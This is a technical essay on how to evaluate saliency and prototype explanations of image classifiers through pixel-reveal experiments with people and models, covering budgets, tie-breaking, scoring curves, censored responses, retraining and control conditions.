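In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) adapted Peek-a-boom, a game in which one player uncovers parts of an image and the other guesses what it shows. They replaced the player who uncovers the image with a heatmap method and had about 3,200 online workers do the guessing. Workers first saw 5% of the pixels and could then see more, for example 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 75%. The exposure rates were the same for all four heatmap methods.

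Lu and colleagues also included a random ranking. This is a useful control, since people will recognise some images from any 20% of the pixels. A method's advantage over the random ranking at the same budget is a better sign of good pixel choices than its recognition rate alone. (The control isn't perfect, because random pixels are scattered and a heatmap's pixels usually form patches.)

### Choosing the budget

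The simplest budget is a fixed fraction of the image. It requires no annotations, and researchers can set it before they see any results. But the same fraction can cover an entire object in one photograph and only a small part of one in another.

Suppose one object fills 4% of a photograph, or 2,007 pixels, and another fills 40% of a second photograph, or 20,070 pixels. A 10% budget reveals 5,018 pixels in each. In the first photograph, a method can reveal the whole object and still have 3,011 pixels left for the background, so any method that roughly finds the object will probably do well. In the second, even a perfect method can reveal only a quarter of the object, so the result depends on which quarter it picks. An average over both photographs therefore mixes how well a method finds the object with how well it chooses the object's most informative parts.

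Setting the budget to the object's own area removes this difference, and setting it to half that area makes the test harder. However, someone has to outline every object, and the outline affects the budget. Siegel and colleagues used existing outlines for photographs and widened each by 3 pixels to include the object's edge. This adds 28% to the area of a square object of 45 by 45 pixels and 9% to one of 142 by 142 pixels.

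Large objects cause another problem, because a budget of 60% of the image makes almost any ranking look good. Siegel and colleagues dropped outlines that covered more than half the image, which left 7,769 of 12,419. The object's area is also a questionable budget for explaining a model, since the model may rely on the surroundings. Lu and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane, which a model might recognise partly by the sky behind it.

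The area of a human importance map, such as one from ClickMe, can also set the budget. It reflects how much of the object people thought was worth showing, so a distinctive object may get a small budget even if it fills the frame. But the area also depends on the game's rules and the number of players. One stray ClickMe bubble can add as many as 196 pixels, or 0.4% of a 224 by 224 image, and additional players can enlarge the painted area but never shrink it. This budget also favors the human map over the explanations it is compared with, because it is exactly large enough to show everything people painted.

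Another option is to show each explanation at its native size, the area that its usual display highlights. This is the right choice for finding out which finished display helps people more, but it can't show which method ranks pixels better, because the area differs along with the ranking. Many heatmaps have no native size, since they colour the whole image and the viewer has to decide which colours are strong enough to matter.

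Testing many budgets instead of one shows whether a method does well with few pixels or only with more, and readers can look up the budget that interests them. Running a model at many budgets takes little compute. Danese and colleagues used steps of 1%, or 502 pixels, on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gave 101 points per curve. People can't judge the same picture 101 times, so a human study needs fewer, more widely spaced budgets.

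Researchers who run a sweep may also be tempted to report the budget with the most pleasing result. Siegel and colleagues chose their default cuts because these gave the highest scores in nearly all cases, though they also checked the best cut for each method and task and found only small differences. A stricter approach is to choose one main budget on a separate set of images, run the sweep on the rest, and publish the whole curve. For photographs with objects of very different sizes, the sweep could use fractions of the object's area as well as of the image's.

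### Ties and maps that run out of pixels

Some maps don't have enough ranked pixels to fill the budget. In ClickMe, for example, players leave much of the image unpainted. Dawoud and colleagues treated pixels without bubbles as irrelevant and kept them hidden. If a human map covers 3% of an image and the budget is 10%, the other 3,512 pixels have to come from those tied at zero.

Software that sorts tied pixels by position would take them row by row from the top left corner. Those 3,512 pixels would form a strip almost 16 rows high along the top of the photograph. In outdoor pictures the strip would often show sky, which might help people recognise a bird or an aeroplane even though the map never selected the sky.

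The Pointing Game checks whether the top-ranked pixel lies on the target. For this test, Danese and colleagues ordered tied pixels at random, using the same fixed seed for all methods, and on most of their datasets they averaged the results over 20 random orders. Counting any tied pixel on the target as a hit would give a completely uniform map a perfect score. In another test, they divided the remaining weight among the pixels tied at the cut. That works in a calculation but not on a screen, where a pixel is either visible or covered.

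Random tie-breaking is fair when only a few pixels are tied at the cut. When thousands are, it scatters dots across the whole photograph and may give viewers a rough impression of the scene. There are several other ways to handle a shortage:

- Leave the remaining pixels covered. This respects the map, but the method then reveals fewer pixels than its competitors and the budgets no longer match.
- Use a second score from the same method to order the tied pixels. WaFR has a second, denser estimate for this purpose, because its main estimate gives many patches the same value.
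- Lower the budget for that image to the size of the smallest map, for every method. This keeps the budgets matched, at the cost of a harder test.
- Drop the image. This also keeps the budgets matched, but it may remove mostly images with small objects.

Lowering the budget for every method is usually the best way to compare them, because no method is then credited for pixels it didn't select. But if one method's maps are nearly always tiny, all the others would be limited to its small budget, so it makes sense to compare that method separately at small budgets.

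A second score should only break ties. WaFR scales its main and dense estimates so that each has a maximum absolute value of 1, then adds 0.15 times the dense estimate to the main one. This can reverse the order of two patches whose main scores differ by almost 0.3. That is fine as part of WaFR's definition, but a researcher who added such a term to someone else's method would be testing a new method.

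### Negative scores and smoothing

Methods such as LRP and occlusion can give pixels negative scores, so the ranking depends on whether the researcher uses the signed score or its absolute value. Suppose four pixels score 5, −4, 3 and 1, and the budget is two pixels. Ranking by signed score reveals the pixels with 5 and 3, while ranking by absolute value reveals those with 5 and −4.

Siegel and colleagues used absolute values for brain scans to find everything that drove the prediction, in either direction. For photographs they discarded negative scores, since their outlines marked the object that belonged to the class. A recognition test is closer to the photograph case because participants have to name the class, so pixels that are evidence against it shouldn't take up the budget. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are all positive, so using absolute values would change the rankings from LRP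 and occlusion but not ProtoPNet's.

The researcher also needs a rule for combining a pixel's scores across colour channels. A pixel might score 3 for red, −2 for green and −2 for blue. If the researcher adds the channels before discarding negatives, as Siegel and colleagues did, the sum is −1 and the pixel drops out. If the researcher discards negatives first, the pixel keeps a score of 3 and may rank near the top.

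Smoothing each map before ranking favours clusters over isolated pixels. In an otherwise empty map, a lone pixel with a score of 9 outranks a 3-by-3 block of pixels that each have a score of 2. Replacing each pixel's score with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it lowers the lone pixel's score to 1 but leaves the centre of the block at 2, so the centre now ranks first. Smoothing before the cut doesn't change the number of revealed pixels, but smoothing or enlarging the revealed region afterwards would, and the pixel budgets would no longer be equal.

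The order of smoothing and taking absolute values also matters. If two neighbouring pixels have scores of 5 and −5, averaging them gives 0, but averaging their absolute values gives 5. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values first and then smoothed their brain maps with a Gaussian filter 4 millimetres wide at half its height.

Smoothing can turn a speckled LRP map into patches that people find easier to read, but it changes a ProtoPNet map much less because interpolation has already smoothed it. Applying the same filter to every method is therefore consistent but affects them unequally. Reporting results both with and without smoothing is sensible, as is omitting smoothing if the claim concerns the original methods.

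### The reveal schedule

The schedule determines how quickly the budget rises and how long people see each picture. It causes problems mainly when methods have different floors (the minimum budget a method is guaranteed) or caps (the largest budget it reaches), as in the 2023 study by Dawoud and colleagues.

Suppose method A has a cap of 10% of the image and method B a cap of one sixth, and both reveal the image in ten equal steps of two seconds each. After six steps, or 12 seconds, A shows 6% of the image and B shows 10%. A doesn't reach 10% until 20 seconds. Comparing the methods at 12 seconds therefore gives B's viewers more pixels, while comparing them at 10% of the image gives A's viewers eight more seconds.

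With $K$ equal steps of $t$ seconds, a method with cap $c$ shows $kcN/K$ pixels at step $k$, after $kt$ seconds. Two methods with the same $K$ and $t$ can therefore show the same number of pixels at the same moment only if their caps are equal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the size of each step instead of the number of steps. If each step reveals one sixtieth of the image, A stops after six steps and B after ten. Pixels and viewing time are then equal for the first six steps, and the comparison should use only those. In a finished study with unequal caps, researchers can sometimes still compare answers at the largest budget all methods reached, if they saved the answers from every step. Viewing time would still differ between methods.

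In the study by Lu and colleagues, workers chose a label or clicked "I don't know", and a wrong answer or "I don't know" uncovered more of the image. With no clock, slow and fast readers can work at their own pace, but the experimenter no longer controls viewing time. On one of the two platforms, workers earned 50 US cents for 20 images, so they had a reason to hurry. Recording the time of each answer would at least show whether workers spent longer on some methods than on others.

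Letting workers try again after a wrong answer also helps them guess. With five labels on the screen, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, but after one wrong answer, a blind guess among the remaining four is right 25% of the time. Part of the rise in recognition at larger budgets could therefore come from ruling out wrong labels. The effect is similar for all methods if they share a schedule, but if one method has more steps, workers get more guesses with it.

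A gradual reveal can also affect later judgements, because someone who sees 20% of an image has already studied 5%, 10% and 15% of it. Viewers can hold on to an early wrong idea, and they have extra time to become sure of a correct one. Showing each person an image at only one budget avoids this but requires many more judgements. Lu and colleagues collected ten evaluations for each combination of 300 food photographs and five rankings, or 15,000 evaluations. Using separate viewers for each of seven budgets would have required 105,000.

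The first step should also reveal too little for most people to recognise the object. A first step of 5% can reveal the whole of an object that fills 4% of the photograph. If most people recognise it immediately, researchers can't tell a method that would have needed only 1% from one that needed all 5%. A short pilot with a few images would reveal this problem early.

### Budgets for gigapixel images

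Percentages that work for ordinary photographs are far too large for some medical images. The microscope slides that Danese and colleagues used had 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels each. One percent of the largest slide is 55 million pixels, about as many as in 1,100 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

Danese and colleagues note that the evidence in high-resolution images may occupy less than 0.01% of the area. Their test removes the top-ranked pixels, but revealing them raises the same problem. If the first step covers 1% of the image, it can include a hundred times as many pixels as the evidence does. The result would then be the same whether a method ranked the evidence first or just inside the top 1%.

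They therefore spaced the budgets on a logarithmic scale, from $2^{-18}$ of the image (about 0.0004%) to the whole image. In an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, the smallest budget is 256 pixels, the area of a 16-by-16 square. If each budget is twice the last, 19 budgets cover the range. Steps of 1% would take a hundred budgets and still miss everything below 1%. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $2^{-18}$ of the image is less than one pixel, so the series would have to start higher.

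For whole slides, they also changed the unit, removing the top 0.1% to 10% of the 224-pixel-wide patches that contained tissue. If empty glass counted too, the budget as a share of the tissue would depend on how much of the slide the tissue fills. On an invented slide with 100,000 patches, of which 30,000 contain tissue, 0.1% is 100 patches if all of them count and 30 if only those with tissue do.

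Even a large budget can miss scattered evidence. On 41 slides with several separate tumour areas, the top 5% of tissue patches in WaFR's ranking reached 51.7% of these areas on average, counting one patch as enough to reach an area. The other methods of its kind reached between 13.9% and 39.2%. A few large tumours may have used up much of the budget, leaving none for small ones, so a study of scattered evidence should report how many areas each budget reaches.

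The published percentages are hard to apply to a test with people on such images. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shows about 2 million pixels at full resolution, so 1% of the largest slide would fill more than 26 screens. A fixed number of patches, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, would be more practical, with the same number for every method and the same time for each patch.

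## Scoring the explanations by what people and models recognise

A reveal experiment records whether each viewer recognised the image, and at what budget. Each method's recognition curve plots the share of images recognised against the budget. The curve rises early if the method ranks the pixels that most help viewers recognise the image near the top.

In a gradual reveal, viewers who recognise an image skip its remaining steps, but the recognition curve has to include them as successes at those steps. Suppose six of ten viewers recognise a photograph at 5% of its pixels and one of the other four does so at 10%. The curve should then be at 70% for the second step. The success rate among viewers who saw that step is only 25%, because it excludes the six who had already recognised the photograph.

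### The area under the curve

The area under the curve sums it up in one number. With budgets $b_1$ to $b_n$ and recognition rates $r_1$ to $r_n$, it is

$$A = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\,(b_i - b_{i-1})(r_i + r_{i-1}).$$

This trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them. If recognition is 0 with nothing revealed, 40% at a budget of 5%, 70% at 10% and 90% at 20%, the strips are 0.01, 0.0275 and 0.08, or 0.1175 in total. Dividing by the largest budget, 0.20, gives an average recognition rate of 59% between 0 and 20%. (In a multiple-choice test the curve starts at the guessing rate, not at zero.)

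The range of budgets strongly affects the measured difference between two methods. Suppose one method leads another by 20 percentage points at every budget up to 10%, and the two tie at larger budgets. Their areas differ by only 0.02 over the full range from 0 to 100%, but their average recognition rates up to 10% differ by 0.20. A study of small budgets should therefore compute the area only up to the largest budget of interest.

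The same horizontal axis can be used when a classifier replaces the person. In a keep test, the classifier receives the same partly covered image, and the experimenter records whether its top answer is right. A removal test covers the top-ranked pixels instead, so the axis becomes the fraction removed and a good ranking produces a small area under the curve.

An experiment in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested 199 online participants and several neural networks on the same masked images. The masks revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked. If the players marked 6% of an image, revealing 50% of those pixels shows 3% of the image, so these budgets need converting to percentages of the whole image before they are compared with those of other studies.

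People and models also need to choose from the same list of answers. If people choose among 17 classes and the model among 1,000, the model has the harder task. The simplest correction is to ignore the model's scores for all but those 17 classes.

### The crowd study by Lu and colleagues

Reveal experiments are older than most heatmap methods. In *BubbleView*, Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) trace them to Gosselin and Schyns (2001), who showed people images through randomly placed windows and inferred the important regions from their answers. Lu and colleagues instead started with finished importance maps and tested how well people did with them.

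They used 300 photographs of food from 30 classes and 950 photographs of animals from 95 classes. They applied all four heatmap methods to the same network, a ResNet50. Vanilla gradients are the gradients of the class score, without the averaging that SmoothGrad adds. Guided backpropagation lets only positive signals through in the backward pass. Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, so its map starts as a 7 by 7 grid and needs upsampling, much like a ProtoPNet similarity map.

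Lu and colleagues also ran keep and removal tests on a classifier, using the same four methods and the random ranking. The table shows the areas under the curves. A larger area is better in the human results and the keep test, and a smaller area is better in the removal test.

| Images and test | Grad-CAM | Guided backprop. | SmoothGrad | Vanilla gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, people | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
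| Food, keep test | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 |
| Food, removal test | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 |
| Animals, people | 0.752 | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.354 |
| Animals, keep test | 0.619 | 0.311 | 0.294 | 0.354 | 0.137 |
| Animals, removal test | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.137 |

On both sets of images, Grad-CAM helped people most and came first in the keep test. But in the removal test, it came last on food, behind the random ranking, and beat only the random ranking on animals. A researcher who ran only the removal test would have dismissed it.

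The shape of the masks is probably part of the reason. Removing Grad-CAM's top pixels cuts a hole in the photograph but leaves the surroundings intact, whereas removing scattered pixels damages the texture everywhere. Lu and colleagues similarly liken removal at large budgets to adding white noise, a known way to fool a classifier.

The rank correlation between people and the keep test, calculated from these areas, is 0.9 for both sets of images. The correlation between people and the removal test is 0 for food and 0.3 for animals. These correlations are rough because they are based on only five rankings.

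Lu and colleagues also checked how many judgements they needed. When they reduced the number per combination of image and ranking from ten to an average of 0.3, the order of the methods on food stayed the same. On animals, only SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients changed places, with areas of 0.624 and 0.622 in the smaller sample. A small study is evidently enough to detect large differences between methods, but detecting a difference of 0.02 takes many more judgements.

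This result is from 2021 and covers one network and no prototype method. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) matches budgets exactly but tests only one budget per image. It introduces a heatmap method that scores blobs of pixels, and its study asked 43 participants to name the object in 20 images each. For three rival methods (PartitionSHAP, Grad-CAM and ShapBPT), the study revealed the top-ranked pixels until their area equalled that of MorphoSHAP's most important blob.

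That budget is matched, but it is MorphoSHAP's native size, which may suit MorphoSHAP better than the other methods. Participants also saw the heatmap next to the masked image. If a heatmap traces a dog's outline, people may recognise the dog from the outline even when the revealed pixels don't help them.

### Viewers who never recognise the image

Workers in the crowd study could continue until they saw the whole photograph. In a study that caps how much of the image viewers see, some reach the last step without recognising anything, and how researchers count them can determine which method scores higher.

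In an invented example, ten people see a photograph with method A, capped at 10%, and ten others see it with method B, capped at 16.7%.

| Method | Cap | Budgets at which viewers recognised the image | Viewers who never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9% | 3 |
| B | 16.7% | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 16% | 1 |

B scores 90% at its own cap, against 70% for A. At a 10% pixel budget, the largest that both methods reach, A scores 70% and B scores 60%, because three of the nine viewers who succeeded with B needed more pixels.

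Average budgets are just as easy to get wrong. Leaving out everyone who never recognised the image gives averages of 5.3% for A and 8.6% for B, but it excludes three failures for A and only one for B. Counting each failure as the cap gives 6.7% and 9.4%, which is unfair to B because a failure counts as 16.7% for B but only 10% for A.

Statisticians call such observations censored. The experimenter knows that a viewer needed more than 10% of the image, but not how much more. The restricted mean deals with this by stopping every viewer at a common budget $\tau$:

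$$M(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(T_i, \tau),$$

where $T_i$ is the budget at which viewer $i$ recognises the image and $n$ is the number of viewers. With $\tau$ at 10%, A's seven successes add up to 37 and its three failures add 30, so the mean is 6.7%. B's first six successes add up to 35. Its other four viewers count as 10 each, whether they recognised the image later or not at all, and the mean is 7.5%. A is better by this measure.

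If the curve jumps at each viewer's budget and stays flat in between, the area under it up to $\tau$ is $\tau - M(\tau)$, where $M(\tau)$ is the restricted mean. This area is 3.3 for A and 2.5 for B, which gives average recognition rates of 33% and 25%. The trapezoid rule with steps of 1% gives higher rates, 36.5% and 28%, because it turns each jump into a slope.

The median is a simpler measure. Half of A's viewers recognised the image by 6% and half of B's by 8%. The caps don't affect these figures because both are below 10%. But ten viewers per method are far too few to support a real conclusion, and A leads by only one person at the 10% budget.

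None of this works if viewers leave before the common budget, for example because of a lost connection or a map that runs out of ranked pixels. Then the study needs a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of viewers who have not yet recognised the image at budget $b$:

$$S(b) = \prod_{b_i \le b}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of viewers who recognise the image at budget $b_i$, and $n_i$ is the number who were still looking just before that budget.

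Suppose that the viewer of A who would have recognised the image at 8% loses the connection just after 5%. Four of the ten viewers have recognised it by then, so $S$ is 0.6. At 6%, five are still looking and one of them recognises the image, so $S$ falls to 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48. At 9%, four are still looking and one more recognises it, so $S$ falls to 0.48 × 3/4 = 0.36. The estimated recognition rate at 10% is therefore 64%. Counting the lost viewer as a failure would give 60%, and dropping that viewer from the data would give 67%.

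The estimate assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. This is reasonable when someone loses their connection, but not if viewers give up because the picture is hard, or if the maps that run out are mostly those of small objects. A Kaplan–Meier curve also can't extend A beyond 10%, where it has no data.

### Keep tests, removal tests and the filler

Papers use several names for the two tests with a model. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) distinguishes removing the most relevant pixels first from removing the least relevant first. The second is a keep test in reverse, because it removes the top-ranked pixels last. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also removes the least relevant pixels first and calls the result a "deletion score", although a higher score is better. In the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues,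 which removes the top-ranked pixels first, a lower score is better. Readers need to check the order of removal before comparing such scores.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* measures the probability of the target class at 128 levels, from the full image to one with 90% of its pixels removed. The smallest budget is therefore 10% of the image, so a method's excellent performance at 2% would not raise its score. The paper also scores fixed budgets of 10% and 20%, which are easier to compare with a study with people.

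Both tests need a filler for the hidden pixels. A person treats a grey area as a cover, but a classifier processes it as part of the photograph. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information the network needed was therefore still in the picture, and the drop came mainly from how unfamiliar the altered images were to the original network.

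Using the same filler for every method doesn't remove the problem, because the shape of the mask matters too. A tenth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image can form a square of about 71 by 71 pixels, whose border with the filler is 284 pixel edges long. If the same number of pixels are scattered so that no two touch, the border is about 20,000 edges long. The scattered version looks much less like a photograph to the network, and an LRP ranking is more likely to produce it than an upsampled similarity map is.

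Other fillers include a blurred copy of the image and values estimated from neighbouring pixels with some noise added. A blur looks more natural than grey but can reveal the object's rough shape. Running the test with two fillers is an easy precaution. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this on one of their datasets with CheXagent, an AI model for chest X-rays. Covering the area a radiologist had marked weakened the model's answer more than covering a random area of the same size. The difference was 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with a blur, so the grey patch itself didn't cause the effect.

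### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat the training five times at each level of removal. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the filler, a drop in accuracy should mean the removed pixels carried information about the class.

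Artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the difference retraining makes. A deliberately reversed ranking puts the 12 useless features first, so they are removed first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, which makes the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy doesn't fall until all 12 are gone and the informative features start to be removed.

On real photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. In the keep version of the test, with retraining, all the methods scored nearly the same.

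Lu and colleagues also tried retraining, but they describe ROAR as altering only the training images and testing on intact ones. The two papers' "ROAR" results therefore shouldn't be compared.

ROAR also favours smooth maps, which would affect a comparison between heatmaps and prototypes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed finished heatmaps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the model. The smoothed maps had better average ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such side effects, they did better in 78 of 81. An upsampled ProtoPNet map is smooth from the start, so it could beat a speckled LRP map in such a test just because its mask is more compact.

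Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels were useful to a new network with the same architecture, but the original network may have relied on something else. Retraining a ProtoPNet also changes its prototypes, so nobody can check afterwards whether the image still matches the original wing prototype.

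Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing LRP, ProtoPNet and a random ranking at five budgets, with five runs each, requires training 75 networks. For most comparisons it makes more sense to test the original network with two fillers and retrain only when they give conflicting results.

### Class score or prototype similarity

With a prototype network, the experimenter can measure either the score of the predicted class or the similarity to one prototype, and the results can be very different. In the woodpecker example from Chen and colleagues, the head matched with a score of about 6.5 and the wing with about 4.4. Suppose a mask keeps the wing and hides the head. With equal weights and ignoring the other prototypes, the wing's similarity can stay at 4.4, a perfect result by that measure, while the class score falls from 10.9 to 4.4, a loss of 60%.

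Xu-Darme and colleagues used prototype similarity to test whether a method had located one match, and it is the right measure for that purpose. The class score is fairer for comparing prototypes with heatmaps, because LRP and occlusion maps usually explain the class score, and measuring prototype similarity instead gives the prototype method an unfair advantage.

The class result can be a raw score, a probability or a right-or-wrong answer. A probability also depends on the other classes, so it can rise when a mask hides evidence for another species. Right-or-wrong answers are less detailed, but a recognition test with people also records them, so both curves can share a vertical axis.

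### Pixels that only a model can read

The keep test agreed well with people in the crowd study, but a model generally can't replace the participants, as Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) show in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for the pixels that a network needs to keep its answer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, and kept the last 5%.

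Three networks trained on full images classified these remnants with accuracies of 92.5%, 94.8% and 93.3%, almost the same as on the full images. On a random 5% of the pixels, their accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the remnants were right 19.2% of the time on average. In an earlier test, people were right roughly 94% of the time on full CIFAR-10 images.

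A ranking of this kind would score near the top in a keep test and near the bottom in a reveal study. The agreement Lu and colleagues found therefore holds for the four heatmap methods they tested but may fail for others. It is most likely to fail for methods that search directly for pixels that preserve the model's output, because nothing in the search favours pixels that people can interpret.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so 5% is about 51 pixels, and people would struggle to recognise an image from any 51 pixels. But Carter and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger photographs. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of the pixels to classify an image with at least 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, most of them were on the edge of the plate and the table.

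If a network identifies pizzas by their plates, a faithful explanation would show the plate, and people would do badly at recognising the pizza from it. A keep test on the original network can help show whether a low recognition rate has this cause. If the network still recognises the image and people don't, the explanation has probably found something the network uses.

### Explaining one network both ways

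If people recognise more images from a ProtoPNet's pixels than from a heatmap of an ordinary classifier, the prototype method may choose pixels better, or the ProtoPNet may rely on parts of the image that people find easier to recognise. Recognition rates can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Results from Carter and colleagues suggest that this confound can be large. They tested other networks on the 5% remnants that one ResNet18 had classified with 94.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. These remnants are extreme cases, and ordinary heatmaps probably transfer better between networks, but two networks of the same design evidently don't have to depend on the same pixels.

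The ranking of explanation methods can also change with the network. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for networks that detect AI-generated photographs. An early version of their detector labelled 96 of 100 edited images as real, and no heatmap method beat a random map on that version. On their final detector, 12 of 17 methods beat the random map on edited images.

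Using the same backbone for both networks helps only a little. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) rebuilt ProtoPNet on the same small encoder as an ordinary classifier and trained both on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier was 83.9% accurate and the ProtoPNet 67.8%. At that accuracy, many of the ProtoPNet's explanations are for wrong answers. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, the pixels that support "cat" are unlikely to help anyone recognise the dog.

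The remedy is to train one ProtoPNet and explain it with both heatmaps and prototypes. Occlusion needs no changes because it only requires the class score. LRP has to pass through the prototype layer, and PRP supplies a rule for this. The prototype ranking comes from the same network's similarity maps, so all the rankings concern the same decision.

LRP starts from the class score and gives each prototype a share equal to its similarity times its weight. PRP then traces each share back to the pixels. If LRP and PRP use the same rules in every layer, the LRP map of the class is the weighted sum of the PRP maps of all the prototypes. Comparing this LRP map with PRP maps would therefore test only how many prototypes the explanation includes. To test the way prototype networks usually display their matches, the prototype ranking has to come from upsampled maps.

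Some studies need a second network, for instance to compare finished systems. They can restrict the test to images that both networks classify correctly, train several copies of each network, and report how much the recognition rates vary between copies. If two copies of the same network differ as much as the two methods do, the results are not evidence that either method is better.

### Control conditions

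Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a chest X-ray classifier. In a test that adds pixels in ranked order, its heatmaps had an area of 0.690, only slightly above the 0.666 for random rankings. In the crowd study, Grad-CAM led the random ranking by 0.305 on food.

Scattered random pixels can be too easy to beat, with retrained models as well as with people. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in CUB and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither mask depended on the model. A study should therefore include several controls, all at the same budget as the methods:

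- scattered random pixels, as a minimum for every method
- a random block of the same area, for methods that reveal compact regions
- a centred block, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle
- the same method's ranking for a different photograph, which keeps the typical shape and position of its regions but has nothing to do with the image on screen

Kuturin and colleagues ran random, centred and edge-map controls, and accepted a heatmap only if it beat the best control by a margin whose confidence interval lay above zero. The best control isn't always the same one. On fully generated images, their centred map did worse than the random map. They computed the interval by resampling whole scenes, because their 368 edited images show only 217 scenes and two edits of one scene aren't independent. Several viewers' answers about one photograph aren't independent either, so a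 recognition study should resample photographs and viewers, not single answers.

No viewer should see the same image twice, since anyone who has recognised a photograph with one method will recognise it sooner with the next. With four rankings and 80 images, the researcher can split the images into four sets of 20 and the viewers into four groups. The first group sees set 1 with ranking A, set 2 with B, set 3 with C and set 4 with D. The second group sees set 1 with B, set 2 with C, and so on. Each viewer then judges every image once, and the four groups together test every ranking on every image.

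Random assignment alone doesn't guarantee that a worker never sees the same photograph twice. The food part of the crowd study had 1,500 combinations of image and ranking, and each worker judged 20. If a worker's 20 had come from the food part purely at random, the worker would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one photograph twice.

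## When equal pixel counts carry unequal information

A matched budget fixes how many pixels each method reveals, but not how much a viewer can learn from them. In a 224 by 224 image, 5,000 pixels can show a bird's whole head or be scattered across the image as isolated dots. Upsampled similarity maps select compact patches, while LRP often selects scattered pixels, so this difference alone could determine the result of a comparison between prototypes and heatmaps.

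### Scattered and connected pixels

People see edges and textures by comparing neighbouring parts of a picture. A solid square of 5,000 pixels contains nearly 10,000 pairs of pixels that share a side. The same number of pixels scattered at random contains only about 1,000 such pairs, and two thirds of the pixels have no visible neighbour on any side. A viewer might tell feathers from fur in the square, but most pixels in the scattered version are isolated coloured dots on grey.

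The scattered pixels don't necessarily contain less information. They sample the photograph about as densely as a 71 by 71 pixel thumbnail would, and people recognise most CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32. The filler between the pixels is what makes the image difficult for a viewer. A network can learn to ignore the filler, which is probably why the networks that Song and colleagues retrained performed much better with scattered holes than with one large hole.

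A pixel budget can favour scattered maps. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argue in *XRAI* that counting pixels heavily penalises methods that mark connected regions, because a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the image. They add that a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of its fur with the same number of pixels. So people may recognise an object from a heatmap whose top pixels trace its edges, even if the traced lines are thin and broken.

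Grad-CAM's lead with crowd workers suggests that solid regions usually do better, since its maps also start as a 7 by 7 grid. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) offer some indirect support in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, where they asked people whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with the objects in photographs. Participants were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than too little, and they accepted maps with nearly binary values more often. People evidently like generous, solid regions, although judging alignment isn't the same as recognising an object.

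This preference does not depend on whether the network used those regions. If a researcher fills a 7 by 7 grid with random numbers, upsamples it and reveals the top 10% of pixels, viewers also see a few solid patches. Such a map is a useful control for any coarse explanation.

### Putting both maps on the same grid

The direct way to measure the effect of coarseness is to make the heatmap equally coarse:

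1. Add up the heatmap's scores within each of the 49 cells of the prototype network's grid.
2. Enlarge the resulting 7 by 7 map with the same interpolation as the similarity map.
3. Rank the pixels, reveal them at the same budgets as before, and test them on viewers who haven't seen the photographs.

As with colour channels, dropping negative scores before summing can give a different ranking from dropping them afterwards, so the researcher should choose the order in advance.

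Suppose that at a 10% budget, viewers recognise 60% of images with LRP and 75% with the prototype map. The result for LRP on the grid could then mean several things:

- At about 75%, the coarse format accounts for the whole lead, and there is no sign that the prototypes chose better regions.
- At about 70%, the format accounts for roughly two thirds of the lead.
- At about 60%, the format made no difference overall, and the prototype map selects regions that people find easier to recognise.
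- Well above 75%, LRP had found the more recognisable regions, but its speckled display hid this.
- Well below 60%, the fine detail was helping viewers, and the prototype map leads in spite of its coarseness.

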